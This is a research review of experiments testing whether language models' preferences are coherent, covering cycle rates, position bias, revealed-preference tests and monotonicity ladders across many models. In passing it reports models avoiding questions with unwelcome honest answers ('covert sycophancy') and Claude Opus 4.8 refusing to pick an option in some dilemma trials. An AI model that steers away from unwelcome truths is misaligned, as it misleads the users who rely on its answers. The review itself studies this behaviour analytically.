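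DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas when the software it ran through left it no room to reason. With reasoning switched on, it was locked on 4 and took clear sides on many of the dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 through Anthropic's subscription command-line tool, 7 through the ordinary API, and 4 with reasoning enabled. Its answers also became more lopsided, but all of that increase came with the switch from the command-line tool to the API, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

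Won and colleagues don't treat the answers given after reasoning as the models' true values. A model might form a preference by reasoning about a question to which it had been indifferent. But DeepSeek's original 50–50 scores are still poor evidence of indifference, because the model had not been able to engage with the dilemmas. The models in the 2025 study also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Most were never designed to reason first, so they may not have had this problem, but their scores alone aren't enough to rule it out.

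A disputed example from the online discussion raises the same doubt. A commenter reported that GPT-4o mini had a 68% chance of choosing $30 over saving one person's life when the life was option A, but almost always chose the life when it was option B. The first author couldn't reproduce this and found the model chose the life over 95% of the time. When the commenter tried again, the probabilities varied between runs. The commenter still thought the indifference argument made sense in general, but suspected the model was choosing which piece of news it would rather hear.

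A more direct test would include an answer option for indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to a set of moral dilemmas and reports separately how often models choose them. The indifference interpretation would be much stronger if models mostly chose "Equal" for the pairs on which, without that option, they gave the same letter in both orders.

### Firm choices and complete preferences

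The distinction between "Equal" and "Depends" also matters for completeness. Indifference is compatible with complete preferences, but a preferential gap is not, and firm answers can hide one. Someone with such a gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album could still answer "album" every time an interviewer insisted on a choice, which would give them a confidence score of 100%. Mazeika and colleagues call confidence only a proxy for completeness, and acknowledge that firm preferences could be arranged at random.

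The instruction to choose can also hide a model's reluctance. Through the ordinary programming interface, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to choose in 10.3% of Won and colleagues' trials. It wrote that a single letter would misrepresent a judgment that depended on the situation, or that the decision wasn't its to make. In a separate comparison, it refused 85 out of 720 times without a system prompt and never with one typical of AI agents. The prompt made the model's choices look more complete, but there is little reason to think it filled gaps in the model's preferences.

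More capable models are not always more decisive, either. On these dilemmas, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was more decisive than Opus 4.8 under all three kinds of access. On a scale where 0 means an even split on every dilemma and 1 means unanimous answers, Haiku scored 0.77, 0.85 and 0.76, and Opus scored 0.34, 0.66 and 0.64. This comparison covers only one pair of models and a small set of questions.

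### What else rises with MMLU scores?

Even the smallest models in the 2025 study have to keep two descriptions apart, imagine the world each implies and match their choice to the right letter. If the weakest models often fail at this, their scores measure how well they follow instructions. Their failures would produce much of the correlation between coherence and capability even if all the models that understood the task were equally coherent. Researchers can check this by excluding models with a strong position bias, as a 2026 re-analysis does.

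The variety of the outcomes is another problem, because a model that has learned common opinion can get many of the easier pairs right. If a model had learned the popular answer to 30% of random pairs and guessed the rest, its held-out accuracy would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 65%, which is where the scale on the researchers' plot begins. If it had learned the popular answer to 84%, its accuracy would be 92%, the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o presumably does better than chance on the remaining pairs, but learning more popular answers could still account for a large rise in accuracy. Pairs of outcomes with similar value, on which people disagree or have no common opinion, would make a better test.

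MMLU scores also rise with release date and with the amount and quality of post-training. Llama 3.1 differs from Llama 2 in all three respects. The full list of models includes seven sizes each of Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5. Comparing sizes within one generation would remove most of the differences in date and training method, but the reported correlations pool all the families.

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models, including base and chat versions, on gambles from human experiments. It found few clear violations of weak stochastic transitivity or the mixture model, and only Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both on the same test. The mixture model consistently described the base models' choices better, while the chat and instruct models showed a different pattern. Post-training can therefore affect how a model's choices vary,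 as well as which options it prefers. The low number of violations also suggests that a model doesn't need to be especially capable to satisfy transitivity on a narrow set of options.

### How often do people's choices form cycles?

Human studies give some idea of what counts as a low cycle rate. In the classic experiment, from 1969, Amos Tversky reported that some people made systematically intransitive choices between gambles he had designed to elicit them. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that the result remained controversial because his analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true ranking. According to *Risky decision making*, a mixture of transitive rankings could have produced his data, and recent attempts to replicate the pattern failed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober,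 in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered Tversky's data along with those from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

People give some intransitive answers in ordinary questionnaires. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, participants compared motives in pairs, and 8% of triads were intransitive. When they compared age, height and weight, which have definite quantities, the rate was still 2.6%. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* found an average rate of 4% among 94 students, about 60% of whom had no violations. Those students could also answer "equally important", so each triad had 27 possible patterns of answers, 14 of them intransitive. Random answers would therefore have given a rate of 52%.

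GPT-4o's rate of about 2.5% is therefore close to people's rate for age, height and weight. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because its rate comes from twenty answers per pair and from outcomes that are often very far apart in value. The human task most like the 2025 questionnaire asks people to choose between goods and sums of money. Peterson and Brown (1998), in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, found that such choices supported transitivity and gave highly reliable individual rankings. Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008) found that people became faster and more consistent as they answered more questions, and were more reliable when comparing a good with money than when comparing two goods. People seem to begin with imprecise preferences and sharpen them with practice, but a language model that gets each question in a new conversation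 cannot practice this way.

Even very simple animals can have low cycle rates. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* estimates that nematodes choosing between smells and tastes are intransitive in about 10–15% of triads. The rate depends heavily on which options the researchers include, and cycles were more common in triads of only smells than in triads that mixed smells with tastes.

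## Does the trend recur with newer models and other kinds of choice?

The models in the 2025 utility study all date from 2024 or earlier, and their answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from 10 providers and made each model carry out the task it picked. They call the results revealed preferences, but economists already use that phrase for preferences inferred from purchases, so "enacted choice" is a clearer name for a choice the model has to act on.

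With newer models and other kinds of choice, cycles also become rarer and preferences stronger as capability rises. The trend is clearest when models choose between questions to answer. When they choose between work tasks, position bias may explain much of the fall in cycles.

### Choosing a task and doing it

The models range from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 12 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which score 57. Wang and colleagues used this index because many of the models score too close to the top of MMLU for it to distinguish them. The newest models date from early 2026, so the study can't show whether the trend continues in later ones.

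In the question experiment, a model saw two questions, wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply, and then answered the question it had chosen. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, with 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. They added 20 synthetic "leisure" questions, which they made by letting models choose what to write about and then having a language model invent questions that would prompt similar pieces.

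The work-task experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from real occupations, with 20 from each of nine economic sectors. The model named the task it chose and began work, and the researchers stopped it after 300 tokens (roughly 200 words) without warning it beforehand.

The model has to do the task it chooses, so the choice has a mild consequence, though it's unclear whether a model has any stake in which subject it writes about. The options are also ordinary requests, much closer to what these models handle every day than an asteroid impact is.

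The researchers sorted the questions into 20 groups, each with one question per category, and compared questions only within a group. They did the same with the work tasks. This gives 900 pairs and 2,400 triads of questions, and 720 pairs and 1,680 triads of work tasks. The three questions in a triad always come from different categories, so a model could avoid every cycle by ranking the ten categories and sticking to that ranking, which is far easier than ranking 200 separate questions.

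Cycle probability is the share of triads in which the model's actual choices went in a circle. To measure preference strength, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Thurstonian model in the 2025 study. It gives each option a single score, s, which they report in Elo points, the unit chess players use for ratings. Leaving position aside, the probability of choosing x over y is:

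P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s(x) − s(y)) / 400))

A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 600 means 97%. Preference strength is the average distance of these fitted probabilities from 50%.

Despite its name, this measure also depends on consistency. Each model seems to have been given each pair only once, so an option can get a high score only by being chosen over most of the others. If a model's choices were circular, its options would all have similar scores, however firmly it made each choice.

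### The size of the trend

For questions, the logarithm of cycle probability correlates with the Intelligence Index at −0.67. Preference strength correlates with the index at 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for work tasks. With only 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for the −0.67 correlation is about −0.86 to −0.32, so the trend is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues repeated the calculations with six other measures of capability. LMArena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and its style-controlled version adjusts for features such as length. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

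| Measure of capability | Cycles, questions | Cycles, work tasks | Strength, questions | Strength, work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | −0.70 | −0.48 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| LMArena, style-controlled | −0.74 | −0.55 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (16 models) | −0.79 | −0.63 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (15 models) | −0.82 | −0.63 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | −0.64 | −0.62 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
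| Release date | −0.69 | −0.41 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

All the correlations have the expected sign, so the trend doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark. But release date correlates with cycles among questions about as strongly as the Intelligence Index does. Twenty models are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of newer training methods. The researchers don't claim that any of these measures causes the trend.

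Models also have preferences between categories of question, and these get stronger with capability, though the trend is weaker. Across the six measures, the correlations range from 0.38 to 0.63 for categories and from 0.55 to 0.84 for individual questions.

### What the models chose

Nearly every model preferred leisure questions to all other kinds, often by hundreds of Elo points. Concept explanations and troubleshooting came next, while all 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgments and product recommendations. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, a pattern Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. Among work tasks, professional and technical services ranked highest and real estate lowest.

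These strong preferences help explain the low cycle rates, because three in ten question triads include a leisure question. A model that always chose the leisure question would have no cycles in those triads.

The models ranked question categories similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. They agreed less on economic sectors, where the median was 0.53 and a few pairs had almost unrelated rankings. The convergence in the 2025 study therefore recurs with enacted choices, but its strength depends on what the models choose between.

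A third experiment had models choose between a short version of a task and a version with twice as many items. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At the same length of output, models usually picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This difference grew with capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 (p = 0.10) among the nine that never do. This is evidence that more capable models have stronger preferences about their work, but the experiment doesn't test whether those preferences fit one ranking.

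The researchers also gave the models free time with a terminal and web access. More capable models tended to cover more topics in a single session (correlation 0.56).

Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models also include data on enacted choices. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report task preferences along five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. These results show which kinds of task the models favour, but comparing how consistent those preferences are from one model to the next would also require a cycle rate, or a similar measure, for each model.

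### Does a cycle caused by position bias count?

The researchers calculated preference strength from fitted scores that exclude position bias, but counted cycles in the raw choices, which include it. This bias is sometimes very large. On work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favours the first option by 964 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of choosing it by 257.

If a model ranks three questions, each 300 Elo points above the next, and has no position bias, its choices would form a cycle about 4% of the time. With Llama 3.3 70B's 483-point position bias on questions and a random order for each pair, the same ranking would produce a cycle about 18% of the time. A fall in position bias could therefore make cycles much rarer without any change in the models' rankings.

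To check this, Wang and colleagues excluded every model with a bias of 200 points or more in either direction. For questions, this removed six models, and the correlation between cycles and capability weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 (p = 0.02). The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, weakened to −0.43 (p = 0.13), so a few models with extreme values may account for much of the remaining correlation. For work tasks, the exclusion removed seven models, and the correlation among the rest was −0.25 (p = 0.42). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the work-task trend.

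They still regard the unfiltered results as more representative, because they consider a model with cyclic choices incoherent whether the cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent utilities. This is reasonable if the question is whether someone could exploit the model. A trader who knew that a model favoured the first option could list first whatever they wanted it to accept.

The trend is less convincing as evidence that capable models have more unified goals, because a model can learn to ignore the order of its options without changing its goals. The researchers also seem to recognise this, since they remove position bias from their measure of preference strength on the grounds that it isn't part of the preference.

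The filtered results don't show that the work-task trend is absent, either. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.35. Five of the seven excluded models were among the nine least capable, so the filter removed much of the capability range in which a trend could appear. The correlation of 0.55 for preference strength is better evidence that something besides position bias changes with capability. It may be slightly too high, because a strongly biased model gives few informative answers, and the fitting method pulls scores together when it has little information. Asking every pair in both orders would have handled position bias more cleanly than excluding models.

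### Capability or reasoning?

The six least capable models in the sample ran without reasoning, while the six most capable either reason before answering or can adjust how much they reason. The trend could therefore be partly due to reasoning rather than general capability.

Position bias fits this explanation. On questions, its average size was 94 Elo points in models with reasoning and 230 in those without. On work tasks, the averages were 101 and 417. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model consider both options more fully. All six models they excluded from the question analysis ran without reasoning, which left only three such models among the remaining 14. The filtered correlation of −0.60 is more interesting as a result, because it comes mostly from differences among models that reason.

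The tedium experiment shows that pooling reasoning and non-reasoning models can mislead. Across all 20 models, the tendency to choose shorter creative tasks had almost no correlation with capability (−0.03). But more capable models leaned towards longer creative tasks among those that always reason, and towards shorter ones among those without reasoning. It would be useful to have the same breakdown for cycles.

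In *Revealed Rationality*, a paper on using economic theory to test and train language models, Andrews (2026) reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions in language models, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens. A controlled test would run the same model with and without reasoning on the same pairs, which would hold its training fixed.

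### Does the model spend its money consistently?

Economists can test preferences by varying prices and seeing what people buy, without asking them what they prefer. Suppose a shopper has $10, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2. The shopper buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. The next day the prices are reversed, and the shopper spends another $10 on 4 apples and 2 oranges.

On the first day, the shopper bought 2 apples and 4 oranges, although 4 apples and 2 oranges would have cost only $8 and left $2 over. This reveals a preference for 2 apples and 4 oranges. On the second day, the shopper bought 4 apples and 2 oranges, although 2 apples and 4 oranges would have cost $8. If more fruit is always better, no utility function can explain both purchases.

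The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function with standard properties, including that more of any good is better, explains all of them.

Afriat also proposed a measure of how serious the violations are, the critical cost efficiency index. Under this measure, a purchase counts as evidence against another basket only if that basket cost no more than a fraction e of the amount spent. The index is the largest e, up to 1, at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the shopper spent $10 each time and rejected a basket that cost $8. If e is 0.9, both purchases still count and the contradiction remains. It disappears once e falls to 0.8, so the shopper's index is 0.8. Roughly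 speaking, the shopper's inconsistency wastes up to 20% of the budget.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at different prices. Depending on the version of the test, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Over 100 runs, the average index for each version was between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for a sample of Americans given the same task. Simulated choosers that divided their points at random violated GARP 99.9% of the time.

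This result covers only one model, so it can't show a trend. But that model is far weaker than today's and still got an almost perfect score, so newer models have hardly any room to improve on this version of the test.

GPT-3.5's preferences were also rather strange. It gave nearly equal weight to meat and tomatoes, to today and next month, and to itself and a stranger, and it responded to prices in much the same way each time. The estimates are close to what it would produce by dividing the points in proportion to the number of units each point buys, whatever the goods are. Following that rule would satisfy GARP perfectly.

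A rule of this kind might fail if the prices were written differently, and GPT-3.5 did become less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit" and left the budgets unchanged. Its average consistency index fell to about 0.9 in three versions and to 0.70 for payments to itself and a stranger. The index also fell, to between 0.78 and 0.91, when the model had to pick from 11 listed baskets. People also became less consistent, but by less than the model did. These harder versions would be a better test of whether consistency rises with capability.

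Using only two goods also limits the test, because longer cycles then can't occur unless two purchases already contradict each other directly. The test therefore provides little evidence about transitivity as a separate requirement. Andrews suggests that GARP would be a more demanding test with more goods and more budgets, which are easy to present to a language model.

In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) surveyed the economic literature for the many separate abilities that rational decision-making requires, built a benchmark to score each one, and tested 14 models to examine the effect of model size, among other things. Because STEER scores performance, any gain with size would be partly a gain in economic skill. A model can be good at working out the best choice for someone with given preferences without having consistent preferences of its own.

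### Risk, return and irrelevant options

In a larger comparison of economic preferences, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments with different expected returns and standard deviations, a measure of risk. All the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and removed the effect of position before checking for cycles, so their transitivity results avoid the main problem with the work-task trend.

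Their transitivity score is the share of cases in which a model that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Random choices would score about 50%. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 85.7%, and the other 11 models scored between 95.7% and 100%. Whenever one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models chose it. However, a study that makes other kinds of options better or worse in steps finds no trend with scale.

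Buchanan and Foster don't report a trend with capability, and one would be hard to detect in scores this close to the maximum. Within model families, transitivity was slightly higher in Qwen3 14B than in Qwen3 8B (98.3% and 95.7%) and in Llama 3.1 70B than in Llama 3.1 8B (100% and 99.4%). Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 100%, well above Haiku, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scored 100%. These differences are in the direction the 2025 study would predict, but most amount to only a few cycles. Paraphrasing the instructions could have a larger effect, lowering Gemma 2 9B's score from 98.6% to 89.0%.

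The models did worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a third investment is clearly worse than the first two, adding it shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. On an index where 1 means the odds stay the same, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, and larger models often scored lower. Llama 3.1 scored 0.92 at 8 billion parameters and 0.76 at 70 billion, Qwen3 scored 0.64 at 8 billion and 0.32 at 14 billion, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.59 while GPT-4o scored 0.30. The two Claude models were about equal.

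A more decisive model can score worse on this index even if its ranking is no less stable, so the apparent trend in the opposite direction may not mean that preferences become less coherent. The index depends on the absolute change in the logarithm of the odds, which tends to be larger when a model's preferences are sharper. In a side experiment, the researchers trained copies of one model to have the same attitude to risk but to choose more or less sharply. The index fell from 0.95 in the least decisive copy to 0.50 in the most decisive one.

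Consistent models can also want different things. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude to risk with a utility function:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, and a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. Every model had a positive β, but the estimates ranged from about 0.003 for the Qwen3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another has 6% and 10%. Qwen3 14B would value them at about 6.7 and 5.6 and choose the riskier one, while Ministral would value them at about −1.4 and 4.5 and choose the safer one. The gap between models is not very robust, though, because Ministral's β fell to 0.004 under both alternative wordings.

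The researchers also asked four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before choosing. This increased position bias in all four, and in Qwen3 8B the bias switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of return without reasoning, and about 14 with it. The reasoning models in Wang and colleagues' sample may do better because their developers trained them to reason, whereas these four were only prompted to.

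Models' moral choices seem to be much harder to fit to a single ranking than their investment choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested five models on 12 sets of short moral scenarios, which varied in severity and presentation order. The choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 pairings of model and set. In only 8 of those 36 was the ranking decisive, with at least 90% of answers on one side of every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, 6 of them decisively. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the contrast with the investment results suggests that a model's consistency in one domain is a poor guide to its consistency in another.

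Training can also raise consistency without making a model more capable in general. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow their utility function with a chosen β, adding penalties for position bias and other inconsistencies. When they aimed for a β of 0.0045, the trained model's choices on new pairs gave an estimate of 0.0046. A second version, trained to be almost indifferent to risk, had no cycles. Both versions gave nearly equal odds to two identical investments, which most of the larger models failed to do. Each took less than three hours to train. Since so little training can make an 8-billion-parameter model this consistent about investments, differences in consistency between models may depend as much on what their developers trained them on as on how capable they are.

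## Do preferences stay in order when an option is made better or worse?

A model that prefers a park to a swimming pool should still prefer the park if it gets better benches. If the model ranks the improved park above the original one but chooses the pool over the improved park, its preferences form a cycle, even if it ranked the original options without a mistake.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences stay in order when an option is made better or worse, partly because a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. They took outcomes from the 2025 utility study, made each one better and worse in steps, and compared every version with the same unrelated outcomes. They found no steady rise in coherence with model size, but Wang and colleagues, in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found fewer preference cycles in more capable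 models.

An agent can fail the test without having cyclic preferences. If it has a preferential gap between the pool and both versions of the park, it could pick the plain park over the pool once and later pick the pool over the better park, without a strict preference in either choice. A clear failure shows that an agent's preferences are incomplete, intransitive or both, but not which.

### Seven versions of each outcome

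The test needs outcomes with a property that can get stronger or weaker. Ajayi and colleagues left out events that either happen or don't, such as the abolition of the US Electoral College, and events with no agreed better direction, such as growth in the number of Hindus. They also left out 17 sums of money, from $1 to $100 million, because these differ only in quantity. That last exclusion is unfortunate because sums of money have the clearest order of all the outcomes.

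Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome, which form a seven-step ladder with the original. In the ladder for "A human is happy for ten minutes", the bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment and the top step is happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. Human reviewers chose 35 ladders for revision.

GPT-5.5 then audited all 146 ladders in three ways:

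- It compared every two steps of a ladder, in both orders, and had to choose the better one at least 95% of the time.
- It argued for and against each of the six moves up the ladder, ten times per move, and judged whether the move changed only the intended property.
- It saw the seven steps in random order and had to rank them exactly as intended.

One hundred ladders passed all three tests, but the second test was lenient. Of the 146 ladders, 22 failed it and only 9 had six clearly clean moves, but the researchers also kept the 115 in between. At least 91 of the final 100 therefore include a move that GPT-5.5 didn't clearly approve. Opus 4.6 may also have an advantage, since it wrote most of the steps it later had to compare.

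### One fall is enough to fail

The researchers compared each step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, such as one about saving an alligator from death. They posed every pair as the 2025 study did, with the same wording and 20 trials split between the two orders. That makes 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model. The win rate for each pair is the share of its 20 answers that favour the ladder outcome.

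The seven win rates against one comparison statement form a curve, and each model has 3,000 curves. A curve is strictly monotone, in the study's terms, if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

A model's strict monotonicity score is the percentage of its curves that meet this condition. The paper gives an example with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90. The curve rises at five of the six moves but fails because the fifth outcome wins slightly less often than the fourth. If the fifth win rate were 0.65, the curve would pass. The example is only an illustration, since the drop is 0.02 and a win rate based on 20 valid answers can't change by less than 0.05.

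The table shows the scores, in percent, with reasoning off and on. "Direct accuracy" is how often a model chose the better of two steps from the same ladder. "Rising curves" is the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Strict monotonicity, off / on | Direct accuracy, off / on | Rising curves, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 / 58.2 | 95.8 / 98.5 | 86.1 / 76.8 |
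| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 / 74.3 | 98.4 / 99.2 | 82.3 / 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3 / 58.6 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 77.2 / 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 / 80.1 | 98.8 / 98.2 | 63.5 / 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 / 70.7 | 98.6 / 97.5 | 79.1 / 75.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 / 74.0 | 97.7 / 94.2 | 89.6 / 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 / – | 95.9 / – | 81.5 / – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 / – | 90.8 / – | 83.6 / – |
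| Mistral Small | – / 59.8 | – / 98.9 | – / 84.0 |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1 / – | – | 87.4 / – |

Strict monotonicity averages 59.5% across the 16 settings, while direct accuracy averages 97.3%. The models nearly always rank a higher step above a lower one when comparing the two directly, but often break that order when each step is compared with something unrelated. The inconsistency is between a model's own answers, so it doesn't depend on anyone else's view of which outcomes are better.

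The difference between 59.5% and 97.3% looks larger than it is, because a curve passes only if the win rate doesn't fall at any of six moves, while a direct comparison tests only one. If falls were independent and equally likely at every move, a score of 59.5% would mean that the win rate fell at about 8% of moves, since 0.92⁶ is about 0.6. The same calculation gives about 4% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning and 20% for GPT-5.4 Nano without it.

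### When is a fall a preference cycle?

A win rate that falls from 0.80 at the worse step to 0.75 at the better one fails the test, but the model still prefers both steps to the comparison statement. *Do large language models rank moral values?* describes a weak utility model, in which choices fit a single ranking as long as the higher-ranked option wins at least half the time. This fall is harmless by that standard, but a fall from 0.75 to 0.25 creates a cycle, because the comparison statement loses to the worse step and beats the better one.

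Under the Thurstonian model that the 2025 study used, a step with a higher mean utility can win less often if its variance is also higher. Suppose the comparison statement has a mean utility of 0 and the fourth step a mean of 0.8, each with a variance of 0.5. The fourth step should win with probability Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. If the fifth step has a mean of 1.0 but a variance of 1.75, it should win with probability Φ(1.0/1.5), or about 0.75. Choices can therefore fit a utility function perfectly by the study's standard and still fail strict monotonicity.

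Chance could also produce falls. If a model's true win rates were 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90, and its 20 answers at each step varied independently, it would fail more than half the time. This calculation overstates the problem, though, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. At that setting a model mostly repeats itself, so the 20 trials provide little more information than one answer in each order. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1.

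A single changed answer can then have a large effect. If the model chooses the fourth step in both orders but the fifth in only one, the win rate drops from 1 to 0.5. This drop could come from position bias in a close comparison, and the comparison statement still doesn't win a majority. An appendix defines measures that would help separate real reversals from noise, such as the number of statistically significant falls, but the study doesn't report them.

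Ajayi and colleagues checked whether the steps affect choices. For each ladder, they used 80% of the pairs to fit a formula that predicts a model's choice from the step and the comparison statement, then tested it on the other 20%. They scored the formula by the probability that it ranks a random win above a random loss, which is 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. The average was 0.918, compared with 0.664 when they shuffled the step numbers. Models clearly respond to better and worse versions, and the failures are exceptions to a trend that is mostly in the right direction.

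Wording may explain some of these interruptions. *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation by MINT, the lab behind the study, shows GLM-4.5 comparing the steps of the happiness ladder with saving an alligator. The win rate falls twice, once from mild happiness to the original outcome and once at the top. The original wording is only that a human is happy, while the steps around it describe the feeling at length. GLM-4.5 may have preferred the more detailed description rather than the milder happiness. Counting the falls at each step would show whether this happens in other ladders, because the original outcome is always the fourth step.

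Such effects are less likely when options are described with numbers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gradually improved an investment from worse than a reference investment to better, and found that the models nearly always switched their choice at some point. The test only checks for a switch, so it would miss a temporary fall in preference for the investment as it improved.

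### Flat curves pass

A model that always answered "A" would score 100% while ignoring the outcomes completely, because its win rate would be exactly 0.5 at every step and so would never fall. A flat curve can also be reasonable. If the comparison statement describes a catastrophe, every level of happiness should beat it every time. Flat curves are therefore weak evidence of whether a model keeps the steps in order.

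Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the study, and its average win rates are notably flat. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves pass but only 58.0% have a significant upward trend, so at least 22% pass without one. That minimum is about 4% for GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning and less than 1% for GLM-4.5 without it. Across the 15 chat-model settings, strict monotonicity and the percentage of rising curves correlate at about −0.47, so models that respond less to the steps tend to score higher.

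The base model has the opposite problem. A tiny drop in its win rate can presumably make a curve fail, because the researchers scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers instead of counting its answers. If a model assigned seven different win rates at random, only 1 curve in 5,040 would pass, so even a 10.1% pass rate is far above chance. An appendix suggests that the base model's curves trend the wrong way, which is hard to reconcile with the result that 87.4% of them have a significant upward trend.

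MINT treats the low score as strong support for the view that a base model contains many personas and post-training selects from them. The comparison with the chat version of GLM-4.5, which scored 79.5%, is weaker evidence than that because the two models were scored by different methods. Rounding the base model's win rates to the nearest 0.05, or scoring both models by probability, would make the comparison fairer.

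### Does reasoning matter more than size?

Without reasoning, strict monotonicity rises from 25.3% in GPT-5.4 Nano to 54.1% in Mini, then falls to 41.3% in Standard. Mini also scores highest with reasoning. Reasoning adds 32.9 percentage points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for Standard, so Nano with reasoning scores higher than Standard without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning has more effect than scale.

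Reasoning improves scores much more in the GPT-5.4 family than in other models. It adds 4.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 2.1 for Nemotron, but lowers GLM-4.5's score by 8.8. The average change outside the GPT-5.4 family is slightly negative.

Some of the gains may also come from flatter curves, since reasoning reduces the share of rising curves by 9 to 12 percentage points in all three GPT-5.4 models. For Nano, reasoning also raises the prediction score from 0.854 to 0.943, but the score with shuffled steps also rises, from 0.615 to 0.679. Most of the improvement seems to come from more predictable responses to the comparison statements rather than greater sensitivity to the steps.

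The researchers also limited the GPT-5.4 models' output to 150 or 200 tokens but allowed the other reasoning models 3,000. If these lower limits included the models' reasoning, they may have cut off some answers, and the researchers discarded unreadable answers.

The evidence on general capability is weaker than the abstract suggests. Ajayi and colleagues say that coherence doesn't seem to emerge from capability, but they don't compare coherence with scores on any capability benchmark. Comparing three sizes of one model family is a poor substitute, especially if the smaller models were distilled from a larger one. The researchers speculate that distillation could make a small model more coherent than its teacher, but Nano's score of 25.3% gives little support to that idea if Nano is also distilled. Reasoning usually raises benchmark scores too, so a gain in coherence from reasoning doesn't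 count against a link between coherence and capability.

Comparisons between model families don't consistently favor the more capable model. Llama 3.1 8B scores 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning, although the two were at opposite ends of the capability range in Wang and colleagues' sample. Ministral, with only 3 billion parameters, matches Nano with reasoning. But Opus 4.6, which is among the most capable models in the study, has the highest score.

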